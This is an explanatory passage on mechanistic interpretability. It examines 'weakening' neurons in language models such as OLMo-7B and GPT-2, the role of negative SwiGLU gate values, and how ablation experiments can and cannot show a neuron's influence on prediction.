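This might also explain why constantly active neurons would weaken signals more often than they strengthen them. A neuron that amplifies a direction on every token does little that an earlier component couldn't do by writing a larger vector. Shrinking a direction on every token seems just as redundant unless other components use the full signal first, in which case writing a smaller vector from the start would not have the same effect.

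Some evidence is compatible with routine clean-up, which would involve reducing most changes to the stream. Oh and colleagues separated the symmetric part of each MLP layer's response to a small change in the stream into independent directions, and checked whether the layer increases or reduces the change along each one. From the fifth to the twenty-first layer of a 405-million-parameter model, directions in which the layer reduces the change made up more than nine tenths of the symmetric part, measured by squared strength. Randomly reassigning the neurons' output weights lowered this share to half.

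However, many other kinds of correction would look the same. Oh and colleagues found that most neurons act through later layers that read their output. If weakening neurons only cleared space, we would expect later layers to respond little to the cleared direction until another component had written something new there.

The clean-up explanation is also harder to apply to GPT-2, where the constantly active neurons with opposed weights are mostly in the first few layers, before the model has had much chance to write and use temporary information. Clean-up in those layers would mostly have to involve the token and position information that the model starts with. Nobody in this line of work has tested whether the frequently active neurons remove information after other components have used it, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

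### Interference between overlapping directions

Weakening neurons might instead correct signals that appear by accident. Directions in the residual stream overlap, so writing along one slightly changes the signal along many others. Neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B, which writes along a direction associated with the token "again", sometimes activates strongly on text with no obvious connection to the word. Gerstner and Schütze suggested that unrelated information had pushed the stream along this direction and that the neuron was reducing the accidental signal.

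A rough calculation shows why such a neuron might be active very often. If OLMo-7B's stream contains 100 unrelated directions, each with strength 1 and a typical overlap of 1/64 with a given direction, their combined effect on that direction has a standard deviation of about 0.16. This interference is small compared with a real signal of strength 1, but some of it is present on almost every token.

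Shrinking the direction by a fixed proportion doesn't make a real signal stand out more clearly from an accidental one. A neuron that removes a quarter of whatever it reads reduces the accidental signal from 0.16 to 0.12 and the real one from 1 to 0.75, so the ratio between them stays the same. To help separate them, the neuron has to act mainly when the real signal is absent. A gate could do this, so the hypothesis predicts that the gate value should be lower on tokens where the direction carries information the model needs. Gerstner and Schütze presented the explanation as a hypothesis about one neuron and did not test it. The explanation also doesn't follow from the correlation, which doesn't measure whether a signal is accidental.

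### A constant component

The residual stream might also contain a component that is much the same on every token. A neuron that reads this component and writes its opposite would be active almost all the time and have a strongly negative input-output cosine. Gurnee and colleagues observed this combination, but neither they nor Gerstner and Schütze tested whether such a component explains it.

It isn't obvious why GPT-2 would need neurons to cancel a constant component of the residual stream. Each of its MLP layers has an output bias, a learned vector that it adds on every token, which could do this instead. OLMo has no bias terms, so neurons would be a more natural way to do it.

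Because OLMo has no bias terms, a steady component of the residual stream must also affect the gates of many of its neurons. If a neuron's gate values follow a bell curve centred on zero, they are positive on half of all tokens. For them to be positive on 90% of tokens, their mean must be about 1.28 standard deviations above zero. Without a bias, this requires the stream to point partly in the direction of the gate weights on most tokens.

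But the component that holds a neuron's gate open can differ from the one the neuron shrinks. Nearly all the weakening neurons in OLMo-7B are conditional, with gate weights roughly perpendicular to their output weights. To cancel a constant component, such a neuron would also need input values that usually have the same sign. If its input were positive and negative equally often, the neuron would pull the signal towards zero from both sides.

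The sign counts in the OLMo dataset can distinguish these two cases. For the "again" neuron, Gerstner and Schütze report a positive gate value with a negative input value on 67.7% of tokens, and negative values for both on 17.34%, so the input value is negative on about 85% of tokens. If the input values follow a bell curve, their average is about one standard deviation below zero, which makes the steady and varying components of the input roughly equal in size. This one neuron from the last layer can't represent the other 13,000 or so weakening neurons in the model, but the same counts exist for all of them.

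## What the sign of the gate changes

A gated neuron computes its activation by multiplying the Swish of the gate value by the input value, so the activation's sign depends on both. But in a weakening neuron, only the sign of the gate value determines whether the signal shrinks or grows.

| Gate value | Input value | Activation | Effect on the signal along the input weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive | A positive signal shrinks |
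| Positive | Negative | Negative | A negative signal shrinks |
| Negative | Positive | Negative | A positive signal grows slightly |
| Negative | Negative | Positive | A negative signal grows slightly |

The activation alone therefore doesn't show whether the neuron is weakening or strengthening a signal. A positive activation could mean that the neuron is shrinking a positive signal or enlarging a negative one.

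The neuron can weaken a signal much more than it can strengthen it. At a gate value of just 0.46, it weakens the signal as much as any negative gate value could strengthen it.

Without this asymmetry, there would be no fixed difference between weakening and strengthening neurons. If opposite gate values, such as −3 and 3, gave exactly opposite results, we could flip the signs of the gate and input weights together without changing the neuron's behavior. The input-output cosine would change sign, so the same neuron would count as weakening in one version and strengthening in the other.

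*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (Ge, Yang and Nie, 2026) reports on small language models trained with a gate of this kind. The gate's output rises to a peak and then falls back to zero as the gate value increases from zero, and it dips below zero and returns in the same way for negative values. At 9 million and 30 million parameters, the models' prediction loss differed by about 0.1% from that of matching SwiGLU models. Small models can evidently predict about as well without neurons whose weights fix whether they weaken or strengthen signals. But models already trained with Swish did depend on its shape. Removing the large positive gate outputs from the trained 30-million-parameter SwiGLU models raised their loss by 0.96, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.6.

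### When the two reading vectors disagree

The angle between the gate and input weight vectors affects which of the four sign combinations occur. If the vectors point the same way, the gate and input values always have the same sign, while all four combinations are possible if the vectors are perpendicular.

Gerstner and Schütze give a two-dimensional example of double checking in which the gate weights are (1, 0), the input weights are (0, 1) and the concept direction is (1, 1). Each quadrant of the plane is one combination of signs. Both weight vectors detect the concept in the upper right quadrant, neither does in the lower left, and they disagree in the other two.

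We can make this a weakening neuron by adding output weights of (−0.1, −0.1). We measure the concept by the dot product of the stream with (1, 1), which is the sum of the stream's two components.

| Stream before | Gate value | Input value | Activation | Stream after | Concept signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2.86 | (2.71, 0.71) | falls from 4 to 3.43 |
| (3, −1) | 3 | −1 | −2.86 | (3.29, −0.71) | rises from 2 to 2.57 |

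In both rows, the gate value is positive and the input value moves towards zero, as expected for a weakening neuron. But in the second row, where the two vectors disagree, the concept signal grows. "Weakening" describes the change along the input weights, so a neuron that uses two different vectors to check for one concept can still strengthen the concept signal.

### A neuron for "again"

Gerstner and Schütze looked most closely at an unconditional weakening neuron, neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B. Its output weights lie close to the direction that the unembedding matrix associates with "again" and a few similar tokens. Its gate and input weights both point roughly the opposite way. The cosine similarity between its input and output weights is −0.85.

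They studied it with GLUScope. An earlier website, Neel Nanda's Neuroscope, lists the texts on which a neuron activates most strongly. GLUScope makes separate lists for the four sign combinations and ranks the texts within each by gate value, by Swish of the gate value, by input value and by activation. Each list has 16 texts, which end two tokens after the token in question to show what came next. The public site covers only a few neurons, but anyone can use the stored data to generate a page for another OLMo-7B neuron in under a minute. The tool does not work directly on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs.

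From the weights alone, Gerstner and Schütze expected the gate and input values to have the same sign on most tokens. The gate and input weight vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.72, which puts them about 44 degrees apart. If the residual stream pointed in random directions, the two values would have the same sign about 75% of the time. In the 20 million tokens of text, they had the same sign at most 32% of the time.

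| Gate value | Input value | Share of tokens | Most extreme activation | Effect on "again" | Texts with the strongest activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | part of the remaining 15% | 3.48 | Raises it | No clear pattern |
| Positive | Negative | 67.7% | −5.12 | Lowers it | Next token is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| Negative | Positive | part of the remaining 15% | not given | Lowers it | No clear pattern |
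| Negative | Negative | 17.34% | 1.58 | Raises it | "Again" is often the next token, or a plausible one |

(The May 2025 preprint lists this neuron with its input and output weights both flipped, so the activation of −5.12 appears there as 5.12. The neuron behaves identically in both versions.)

On about two thirds of tokens, the gate vector detects evidence against "again" while the input vector detects evidence for it, and the neuron lowers "again". One of the strongest examples is the end of a sentence about someone jumping off the roof of an apartment building, where the next word is "Meanwhile". In the preprint, Gerstner and Schütze suggested that the neuron may ensure that the model predicts words like "meanwhile" and not the fairly similar "again". In the later GLUScope paper, they wrote only that the pattern was "not obviously related" to "again".

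This is also the combination for which the two-dimensional example gave an ambiguous result. Lowering "again" moves the input value towards zero but makes the gate value larger, because the gate weights point towards "minus again". The neuron reduced the stream's preference for "again" if the stream favoured it overall, but pushed the stream further away if it was already against "again". The signs don't show which happened more often. Finding out would require measuring the stream along the output direction on the same tokens.

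When both values are positive, the stream points away from "again" as measured by both vectors, and the neuron raises the token's score. The strongest activation is on "door" just before "often", and the next strongest is in the middle of a passage about volcanoes, although we might expect texts in which "again" would be slightly odd. Gerstner and Schütze attributed these activations to accidental overlap between directions.

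The easiest texts to interpret are those where the gate value and the input value are both negative. Many of the strongest activations occur on the word "once", which is often followed by "again". The residual stream already ranks "again" highly at this point, but the model might still predict another token. The gate value is slightly negative, so its Swish is too, and multiplying that by the negative input value gives a positive activation. The neuron therefore strengthens the signal for "again", although its weights suggest it would weaken it.

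Gerstner and Schütze describe "again" as weakly present in these cases. That fits the gate value but can't fit the input value in the strongest example. Since Swish never falls below −0.28, an activation of 1.58 requires an input value of about −5.7 or lower. The input vector must therefore detect "again" strongly, while the gate vector detects it only slightly. A large input value can partly make up for Swish's small output, so a negative gate value could still have a noticeable effect.

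An activation of 1.58 is still small for this neuron. A list of its 16 largest positive activations would contain only texts where both values are positive, and a list of its most negative ones would contain only texts where the two values have opposite signs. "Once again" would not appear in either list.

### A neuron for "these"

Neuron 10900 in layer 29 is the borderline conditional weakening neuron that promotes "these" when the stream favours a next token such as "nowadays". Its activation pattern is simpler, with a maximum of 12.79 and a minimum of −2.18, so Gerstner and Schütze interpreted only the positive side.

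The neuron weakens the signal against "these", so a person looking only at its output would see it promote that token. Many people would probably not call that suppression.

The two reading vectors have a cosine of 0.499, so they are 60 degrees apart. A third of the directions in the plane they span have a positive dot product with both, compared with a quarter for perpendicular vectors. The neuron therefore gains some precision from double checking, though less than in the idealised example.

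The strongest activation comes at the end of a clause about how social media tools "come and go at the drop of a hat". The neuron promotes "these" there, which is plausible because "these days" would fit. But the next token in the text is a full stop, so promoting "these" would have made the prediction slightly worse. The most negative activation comes in a French sentence about the color of a dress, with no evident connection to "these".

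### How far two neurons can be trusted

Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that readers could accuse them of cherry-picking. They wanted one example of each of their six classes and considered only neurons whose output weights clearly promote or suppress a particular set of tokens. For five of the classes, including both kinds of weakening neuron, they chose the neuron with the highest kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few tokens stand out from the rest.

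Choosing neurons by a fixed rule is better than picking them by eye, but this rule favors neurons that are easy to interpret. Only 88 of OLMo-7B's 12,483 conditional weakening neurons (0.7%) have the kind of output weights it requires. Such neurons tend to be in the last layers, and all six examples are. The conditional weakening neurons in the middle of the model, where freeing space in the stream would be most useful, may do something quite different.

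The preprint briefly describes one more weakening neuron, number 9996 in layer 30. From its weights, it appears to lower the scores of unusual tokens when the stream favours them and to raise the scores of common English words when the stream points away from them. It also writes a direction that makes 15 attention heads in the next layer attend more to the first token, and heads have almost no effect when they attend there. If this is right, the neuron affects the prediction partly by reducing the effect of attention heads, which would not show up in an analysis of its output tokens alone. Gerstner and Schütze call most of these additional analyses "quick and dirty".

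The text examples are also a small sample. For the "again" neuron, both values are negative on about 3.5 million of the 20 million tokens, and the list of strongest activations contains 16 of them. A pattern that is clear among the strongest activations may not hold for ordinary ones, which are much smaller. The same people chose the neurons, read the texts and proposed the explanations. A blind test would be more convincing. For example, readers who don't know the neuron's weights could try to guess which texts activate it.

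Gerstner and Schütze offer their readings as possible interpretations, but they are bolder about the negative side of Swish. They say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to show that it can play a crucial role in how transformers work. The "again" neuron shows that a negative gate value can change what a neuron does, and in a sensible direction. But they did not test whether removing the neuron's contribution made "again" less likely, so the case study can't establish that the role is crucial.

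### Setting negative gate values to zero

In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Kong and colleagues did remove contributions of this kind, but from neurons selected differently. They ran each model on Wikipedia text, recorded every neuron's gate values, and rescaled them to have mean zero and variance one. They then computed the Wasserstein distance between each neuron's values and a standard bell curve. This distance measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. They call the neurons with the largest distances Wasserstein neurons.

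Such neurons tend to give very different gate values for nearly identical inputs. In Pythia 1.4B, an ungated model, one of them strongly separates the preposition "for" from "the". For eight of the ten pairs of inputs that it separated most, both values were negative. Two such values still differ after the activation function. In a gated model, for example, Swish is about −0.27 at a gate value of −1 and −0.03 at −5, so the first contribution is about eight times as large as the second. In Llama 3.1 8B, pairs with two negative values are less common and occur mostly in early layers.

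Damaging a model makes it worse at most things, so Kong and colleagues compared two interventions that raised perplexity by the same amount. In the first, they zeroed the negative gate values of these neurons. In the second, they did the same to the neurons closest to a bell curve. For the benchmarks, the first intervention altered 1% of neurons, while the second altered 40% in Llama, 50% in Mistral 7B and 20% in Qwen3 8B.

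The two grammar tests, BLiMP and TSE, consist of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs, and TSE has about 350,000 that concentrate on a few constructions, such as subject-verb agreement. A model gets a pair right when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The last column of the table averages eight multiple-choice tests of science knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness.

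| Model | Neurons altered | BLiMP | TSE | Other tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 81.2% | 84.4% | 73.8% |
| | 1% Wasserstein | 77.5% | 55.2% | 69.9% |
| | 40% comparison | 81.5% | 85.9% | 63.3% |
| Mistral 7B | none | 83.3% | 84.6% | 73.2% |
| | 1% Wasserstein | 77.9% | 54.6% | 72.3% |
| | 50% comparison | 82.8% | 87.2% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | none | 82.5% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
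| | 1% Wasserstein | 80.6% | 78.6% | 72.9% |
| | 20% comparison | 81.3% | 82.4% | 73.2% |

In Llama and Mistral, altering a selected 1% of neurons lowers performance on TSE nearly to chance, while altering 40% or 50% of the other neurons slightly improves it. On the other tests, altering the larger group does far more harm than altering the selected 1%. Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation, which means that each intervention mainly damages what the other mostly spares. Altering a random 1% of neurons made almost no difference to either kind of test.

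The effect on BLiMP is much smaller, between 2 and 5 percentage points, so "grammar" here mainly means the constructions in TSE. The double dissociation doesn't hold in Qwen, where altering the Wasserstein neurons does more damage to grammar but also, on average, slightly more to the other tests. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the results vary by model.

They also tried replacing each negative Swish value with its absolute value. With 2% of neurons altered, perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277, more than it did when they set the positive gate values of those neurons to zero. They concluded that the negative sign itself carries essential information. Part of the damage may come from the size of the change, because changing −0.2 to 0.2 moves the activation twice as far as changing it to zero. Still, doubling a small change seems unlikely to explain such a large increase on its own. If any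 of the altered neurons were weakening neurons, this change would have made them weaken signals on tokens where they normally strengthen them slightly.

Kong and colleagues did not select neurons for opposed weights, so we don't know how many of the neurons in their experiment had them. The experiment shows that models use negative gate values, which makes the account of the "again" neuron more believable, but it does not show that weakening neurons in general use them.

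There is some reason to expect little overlap. In Llama, altering the early layers did the most damage to grammar, and altering the first four layers alone increased errors by 20% on words such as "ever", which normally need a negative context. Neurons in Llama's early-middle layers tend to strengthen signals. If the important Wasserstein neurons resemble their neighbours, the intervention mostly removed slight weakening by strengthening neurons, the reverse of what the "again" neuron does. Both research groups studied Llama 3.1 8B and published their code, so it would be easy to check by computing the input-output cosines of the selected neurons.

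## What ablation shows about next-token prediction

In an ablation experiment, researchers replace a neuron's activation with another value, run the model again on the same text, and measure how its predictions change. The claim that weakening neurons have an unusually large influence needs such evidence, because opposed weights and frequent activity show only that a neuron could affect a prediction.

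The claim that weakening neurons have outsize influence appears in the title of a paper that Gerstner and Schütze cite as an anonymous 2025 submission, "Weakening neurons: a newly discovered read-write functionality in transformers with outsize influence". Their GLUScope paper describes two findings from that submission, the correlation with activation frequency and the behavior of the "again" neuron, but no ablation. Their May 2025 preprint has no ablation experiments either, so neither paper shows how large the influence is or which other neurons it is being compared with.

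No independent group appears to have replicated the claim. Oh and colleagues come closest, with experiments on ungated models they trained themselves.

Ablation studies of other neurons show what a convincing test would have to control for and how easily the same neuron can look important in one experiment and irrelevant in another.

### Measuring the damage

The usual measure of next-token prediction is the loss, the average of −ln(p) over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Its unit is the nat. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a rise of 0.1 nats multiplies perplexity by about 1.105 and lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 9.5%, for example from 50% to 45%. Kong and colleagues doubled perplexity by altering 2% of the neurons in Llama and Mistral, which raised the loss by about 0.69 nats.

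The same average increase in loss can come from very different kinds of damage. With an average increase of 0.1 nats, every prediction could be slightly worse, or 99% could be unchanged while the loss on the remaining 1% rose by 10 nats, which divides the correct token's probability by about 22,000. Removing a constantly active neuron might make every prediction slightly worse, while removing a rarely active one might make a few much worse.

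Removing a neuron that affects only a few words may barely change the average loss on ordinary text. If removing it raises the loss by one nat on one token in 2,000 and doesn't change it elsewhere, the average rises by only 0.0005 nats. An experiment on a neuron like the "again" neuron would have to measure the loss separately at the positions where "again" is plausible.

Loss also doesn't show how the predictions changed. Suppose a neuron lowers the model's confidence by halving the logits of three possible next tokens, from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 0.5 and 0.

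| | With the neuron | Without the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the three tokens | 51%, 31%, 19% | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| Entropy, in nats | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| Loss if the first token comes next | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Loss if the third token comes next | 1.68 | 2.41 |

Ablating these neurons makes the model more confident, which lowers the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability across tokens. The ranking of the tokens stays the same. The loss can rise or fall depending on which token comes next, so on a short text the ablation might appear to improve predictions, worsen them or have no effect.

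Another measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the two sets of probabilities without using the actual next token. It is the average change in loss over all possible next tokens, weighted by their original probabilities, and is about 0.07 nats in the example. This equals the expected rise in loss if the original probabilities are accurate. If they aren't, an ablation can produce a large KL divergence and still improve the model. A neuron can therefore have a large effect on the output without being useful, and "influence" could refer to either its effect or its usefulness.

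### Three ways to remove a neuron

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over many texts. Resampling ablation replaces it with the neuron's activation on another text.

For example, a weakening neuron might remove a quarter of the signal it reads. If the signal has strength 2 on half of all tokens and 4 on the other half, the neuron removes 0.5 on the first half and 1 on the second, or 0.75 on average.

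| | Signal that started at 2 | Signal that started at 4 | Average squared change from the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron intact | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 2 | 4 | 0.625 |
| Mean ablation | 1.25 | 3.25 | 0.0625 |
| Resampling ablation | 1 or 1.5 | 3 or 3.5 | 0.125 |

By this measure, zero ablation changes the stream ten times as much as mean ablation, although both remove the same neuron. In general, if a neuron's activation has mean m and standard deviation s, the average squared change is proportional to m² + s² for zero ablation, s² for mean ablation and 2s² for resampling. (The 2 appears because resampling replaces one varying number with another that varies independently.)

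Zero and mean ablation differ by m², which comes from the neuron's constant contribution. For a neuron that is inactive on most tokens, this is usually small compared with s². But a neuron that adds nearly the same vector on every token has a large m and a small s, and zeroing it removes a vector that the later layers have always received. The model might then fail badly even if the neuron carries almost no information about the text, and adding back one fixed vector could repair most of the damage.

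Whether to count the constant part as influence is partly a matter of definition. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) raises the same question for any component that writes to the stream, including attention heads that attend to early tokens by default and so add a constant at every position. The model may well need that constant, but adding it doesn't count as weakening, which is a response to a signal. If most of the damage from zeroing weakening neurons disappeared under mean ablation, their influence would have little to do with weakening.

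In a gated model, a neuron can be active on every token and still have an average contribution of about zero. This happens if the gate is always open and the input value is positive and negative equally often. Zero and mean ablation then have nearly the same effect, but resampling can make a weakening neuron strengthen the signal. For example, if the signal is 2 and the neuron would normally subtract 0.5, an activation copied from a token where the signal was −2 adds 0.5 instead, so the signal ends at 2.5.

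Comparisons of the methods on real models fit this arithmetic. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) removed randomly chosen neurons from the attention heads of OPT-1.3B and Mistral 7B, 10% at a time, until none were left. Resampling did by far the most damage. Mean and zero ablation did similar damage, as we would expect if most of these neurons average near zero. Setting each neuron to its most common activation value did the least. This ranking may not hold for MLP neurons that are nearly always active, for which zeroing could easily do the most damage.

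*Optimal ablation for interpretability* proposes ablating with the constant that keeps the loss as low as possible, which by definition does no more damage than zero or the mean. Any remaining damage must come from losing the neuron's variation from token to token, so this would be a particularly useful test of signal-weakening neurons that are almost always active.

Resampling can also insert information. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested small models on questions that require two steps, the first of which might be to identify the main character of *The Lion King*. The experiment copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a question that asked only for the first step into the two-step question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 10 of 11 cases in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Using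 12 random neurons instead never changed an answer. A large effect from resampling can therefore mean that the new value was misleading, rather than that the model depended on the old one.

The same experiment compared zeroing with resampling, which substitutes values from another question, on a second group of neurons selected for the damage that zeroing them caused. In Qwen3-1.7B, the damage scores were 1.31 for zeroing and 1.37 for resampling, with heavily overlapping uncertainty ranges. Since typical values from the wrong question did no less damage than zeros, those neurons seem to matter for the information they carry about the particular question. A similar result for weakening neurons would make it much less likely that ablating them has an effect only because it removes a constant contribution.

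### Choosing the comparison neurons

Calling the effect of some neurons "outsize" implies a comparison with other neurons. The simplest comparison is to ablate the same number of random neurons. The numbers should match because damage doesn't grow in proportion to how many neurons are ablated. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested GPT-2 neurons that write to induction heads, the attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. Mean-ablating the 100 neurons with the strongest connections to these heads removed less than 1% of the model's gain from repetition, while ablating the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, removed 19.5%.

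Each of the experiment's five random sets also had as many neurons in each layer as the selected set. At 1,000 neurons, ablating these random sets destroyed a median of 0.1% and at most 0.9% of the gain. Matching layers matters even more for weakening neurons, because they are very unevenly distributed across layers. Removing the 1,418 conditional weakening neurons in layer 9 of OLMo-1B would remove a sixth of that layer's neurons, while a random set of the same size spread over all 16 layers would remove about 1% of each. The first ablation might do more damage simply because it is concentrated in one layer.

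Removing the 1,000 neurons also raised GPT-2's loss on natural text by 0.11 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.12. So neurons chosen for their role in one behavior can also affect ordinary prediction. If removing weakening neurons caused a similar rise, it would be hard to interpret without knowing how much removing matched neurons raises the loss.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) selected neurons associated with 16 constructs, including "Try" and "Lambda", and zeroed them at positions where the construct's grammar determines the next token. It compared each selected set with 200 random sets of the same size. In the fully trained model, zeroing the selected neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing random ones. For "Try", the difference was 5.95 nats. The loss before ablation was only 0.088 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token fell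 from about 92% to less than 0.3%.

A few of the random sets did far more damage than the rest, which makes it risky to use only a small number of them for comparison. If one random set in 20 is very damaging, five sets have only about a 23% chance of including at least one. An experiment with five sets would usually miss them and could make the selected neurons look more exceptional than they are. If it did include one, the average damage for random sets would rise sharply and hide a real difference.

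Oh and colleagues compare the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each layer with three other groups, matched by number and layer: neurons that amplify what they read, neurons with output weights of similar length, and random neurons. The comparison neurons can still differ from the coupled ones in how often they are active and how much they add to the stream each time. Even two neurons with equally long output weights can make very different contributions if one has much larger activations.

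Whether to match comparison neurons for activation frequency depends on what the experiment is meant to show. An experiment that measures how much a model relies on its weakening neurons should not match for frequency, because frequent activity may be part of what makes those neurons important. Testing whether the weakening itself makes them important requires comparison neurons that are active about as often. These may be hard to find, since Gurnee and colleagues reported that few of the constantly active neurons in GPT-2 lack opposed weights.

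### Changing the sign instead

Because comparison neurons are scarce, each neuron can serve as its own comparison. Reversing only the sign of its output weights preserves their length and leaves the input weights unchanged. The neuron initially responds to the same tokens with the same strength, but it now strengthens the signal. Activation frequency and output size therefore can't explain the result, except where altered neurons in earlier layers change the neuron's input.

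Oh and colleagues reversed the output weights of the opposed neurons in their ungated models, which shifted the predictions towards common tokens. One interpretation is that these neurons normally suppress words that are frequent in any text. This would be useful because a model should predict "the" fairly often when it has no information about the context, but less often when the context favours other words.

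The change may instead damage the model's use of context, and a model damaged in this way tends to predict common tokens. Reversing the output weights of other neurons would help to distinguish between the two explanations if those changes raised the loss by the same amount. Reversing a neuron's output weights is also a stronger intervention than ablating the neuron. If a neuron subtracts 0.5 from a signal, zeroing it changes the signal by 0.5, but reversing its output weights changes the signal by 1.

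In another experiment, Oh and colleagues paused training at one of four points, reassigned output vectors to different neurons within each layer, and then continued training as before. Each output vector gradually adapted to its new neuron, while that neuron's input side changed little. This is good evidence that training actively maintains the relationship between what a neuron reads and what it writes, so opposed weights are unlikely to be just a leftover from early training. But the experiment didn't measure how much worse the predictions would be without the opposed neurons.

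Ordinary ablation removes a neuron's entire output. A more precise intervention would subtract only the part that lies along the neuron's input weights and opposes the signal, leaving the rest in place. The control would be to subtract an equally long component in a random direction. If the first change did much more damage than the second, that would be strong evidence that the weakening matters.

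In gated models, researchers could also use the method of Kong and colleagues to remove a neuron's contribution only when its gate value is positive, or only when it is negative. A weakening neuron weakens the signal when the gate value is positive and slightly strengthens it when the gate value is negative, so this would test the two effects separately. An ordinary ablation removes both, and researchers can't tell from an overall rise in loss which one the model needed.

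### Direct effects and effects through later layers

A neuron can change the logits directly, because its output stays in the residual stream until the unembedding matrix is applied. It can also change what later attention heads and neurons do. Ordinary ablation measures both effects together, since everything after the ablated neuron runs again on the altered stream.

A neuron's direct and indirect effects on a token's logit can partly cancel. Suppose a neuron directly lowers the logit by 0.5, and a later neuron responds to the weaker signal by raising the logit by 0.3. Removing the first neuron then raises the logit by only 0.2. Such compensation is one form of self-repair. Analyzing only the first neuron's output weights would give its direct effect and overstate its influence on the prediction. For this reason, Oh and colleagues compare the token effects suggested by a neuron's output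 weights with the effects of removing the neuron entirely.

They found that few neurons in their largest models visibly affect the logits, and most of those are in the last layers. Of the four strongly coupled neurons they present as examples, two change the logits for the next token. The other two change none of these logits, but they oppose the direction they read and affect neurons in later layers.

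These results come from ungated models with at most 405 million parameters, but the distinction should apply to gated models too. An unconditional weakening neuron in the last layer has almost no later computation to act through, so its effect must be nearly all direct. Conditional weakening neurons in the middle layers of OLMo-7B have many layers after them, so their direct effect on the logits could be small even if the model depends on them heavily.

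Researchers can separate a neuron's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later layers by removing the neuron and holding the outputs of all later layers at the values they had when it was present. The remaining change in the logits is the direct effect. Subtracting it from the total change gives the effect through later layers.

Separating the direct effect of removing a neuron from its effect through later components would be a fair test of the memory-management hypothesis. If the neuron clears a direction so that later components can reuse it, removing the neuron leaves old information mixed with new. The damage should then come mainly through the later components that read this mixture, and it should be greatest on texts where new information is written to that direction. If the damage were mostly direct, the neuron would more likely be correcting the scores of particular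 tokens.

### Removing neurons singly or together

Experiments that remove one neuron at a time can badly underestimate its importance when other neurons do much the same work. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) gives an unusually clear example, a group of six neurons associated with "an" followed by a vowel. The experiment ablated all the other MLP neurons in the six layers that contain them, except those that are always on. It then tested all 64 combinations of keeping or removing the six neurons on 100 prompts.

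| Members of the group kept | KL divergence from the intact model, in nats |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| Neuron 11888 in layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| That neuron and neuron 3846 in layer 5 | 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

Neuron 11888 reduces the divergence by 3.88 nats when the other five members are absent, but removing it barely changes the prediction when they are present. Reporting only one of these results would make the neuron look either indispensable or useless. The paper calls this arrangement "redundant voting" because the neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace one another.

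Weakening neurons could easily be redundant. If several of them shrink the same direction and one is removed, those in later layers would read a stronger signal and shrink it more. The effects of removing each neuron on its own would then add up to less than the effect of removing them all at once. Removing thousands of neurons together could instead overstate their role, because it may push the stream so far from its usual range that the damage is weak evidence of what any of them normally does.

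Keeping the always-on neurons active was probably necessary. They affect every prediction, so removing them with the rest could have spoiled the model's output whichever of the six neurons remained. But this complicates a study of weakening neurons, because some of the always-on neurons may be weakening neurons themselves. Reporting their results separately would show whether a few constantly active neurons account for most of the group's influence.

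### Influential neurons found in other ways

Other researchers, in work presented at ICLR in 2026, selected neurons by their influence. They used noise to find the neurons to which a model was most sensitive, then disrupted them to check whether the model needed them. Disrupting only a handful made the model's language ability collapse. As the number of disrupted neurons increased, performance fell abruptly rather than steadily.

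These results make it plausible that a small group of neurons could have an outsize influence, but they also weaken the comparison with random neurons. If a few critical neurons can disable a model, a large group may look influential only because it includes one of them. Removing all 13,330 weakening neurons in OLMo-7B might do enormous damage even if 13,320 of them hardly mattered. Researchers could test this by removing random halves of the group and checking whether the damage is similar each time.

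Influential neurons can also harm a model's performance. Researchers working on fine-tuning looked for neurons with a disproportionate effect on high-confidence predictions, because they thought these neurons support shortcuts specific to one dataset. They measured the effect with integrated gradients, which estimates a neuron's share of an output by adding up how the output changes as the activation moves from a baseline to its actual value. Pruning the neurons they found improved the models' results on multiple-choice tests more than earlier adaptation methods had.

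The improvement came from pruning combined with fine-tuning, so removing the same neurons might not help with predicting ordinary text. But it does show that a neuron can contribute strongly to a model's answers and still make them less reliable. So if we measured only how much the predictions changed when weakening neurons were removed, we wouldn't know whether the predictions got worse.

It isn't known how many of the neurons in either line of work are weakening neurons. About 3.8% of the neurons in OLMo-7B are, so a random sample of five would have about a 17% chance of including at least one. One or two weakening neurons among five critical neurons in a single model would therefore be weak evidence of a connection. A consistent excess across many models would be much stronger evidence, and checking for it would require only the list of critical neurons and the weights for each model.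 Weakening neurons have one advantage as a test case, because researchers choose them from their weights before measuring any damage from ablation. Neurons chosen for their effect on predictions are bound to look influential on the same kind of text.

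## What ablation shows about factual recall

When a language model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the answer has to come from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. In their May 2025 preprint, Gerstner and Schütze proposed that strengthening neurons help retrieve facts like this one, and that weakening neurons later remove whatever isn't needed for the prediction. Ablation could test both claims.

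### How a model might recall a fact

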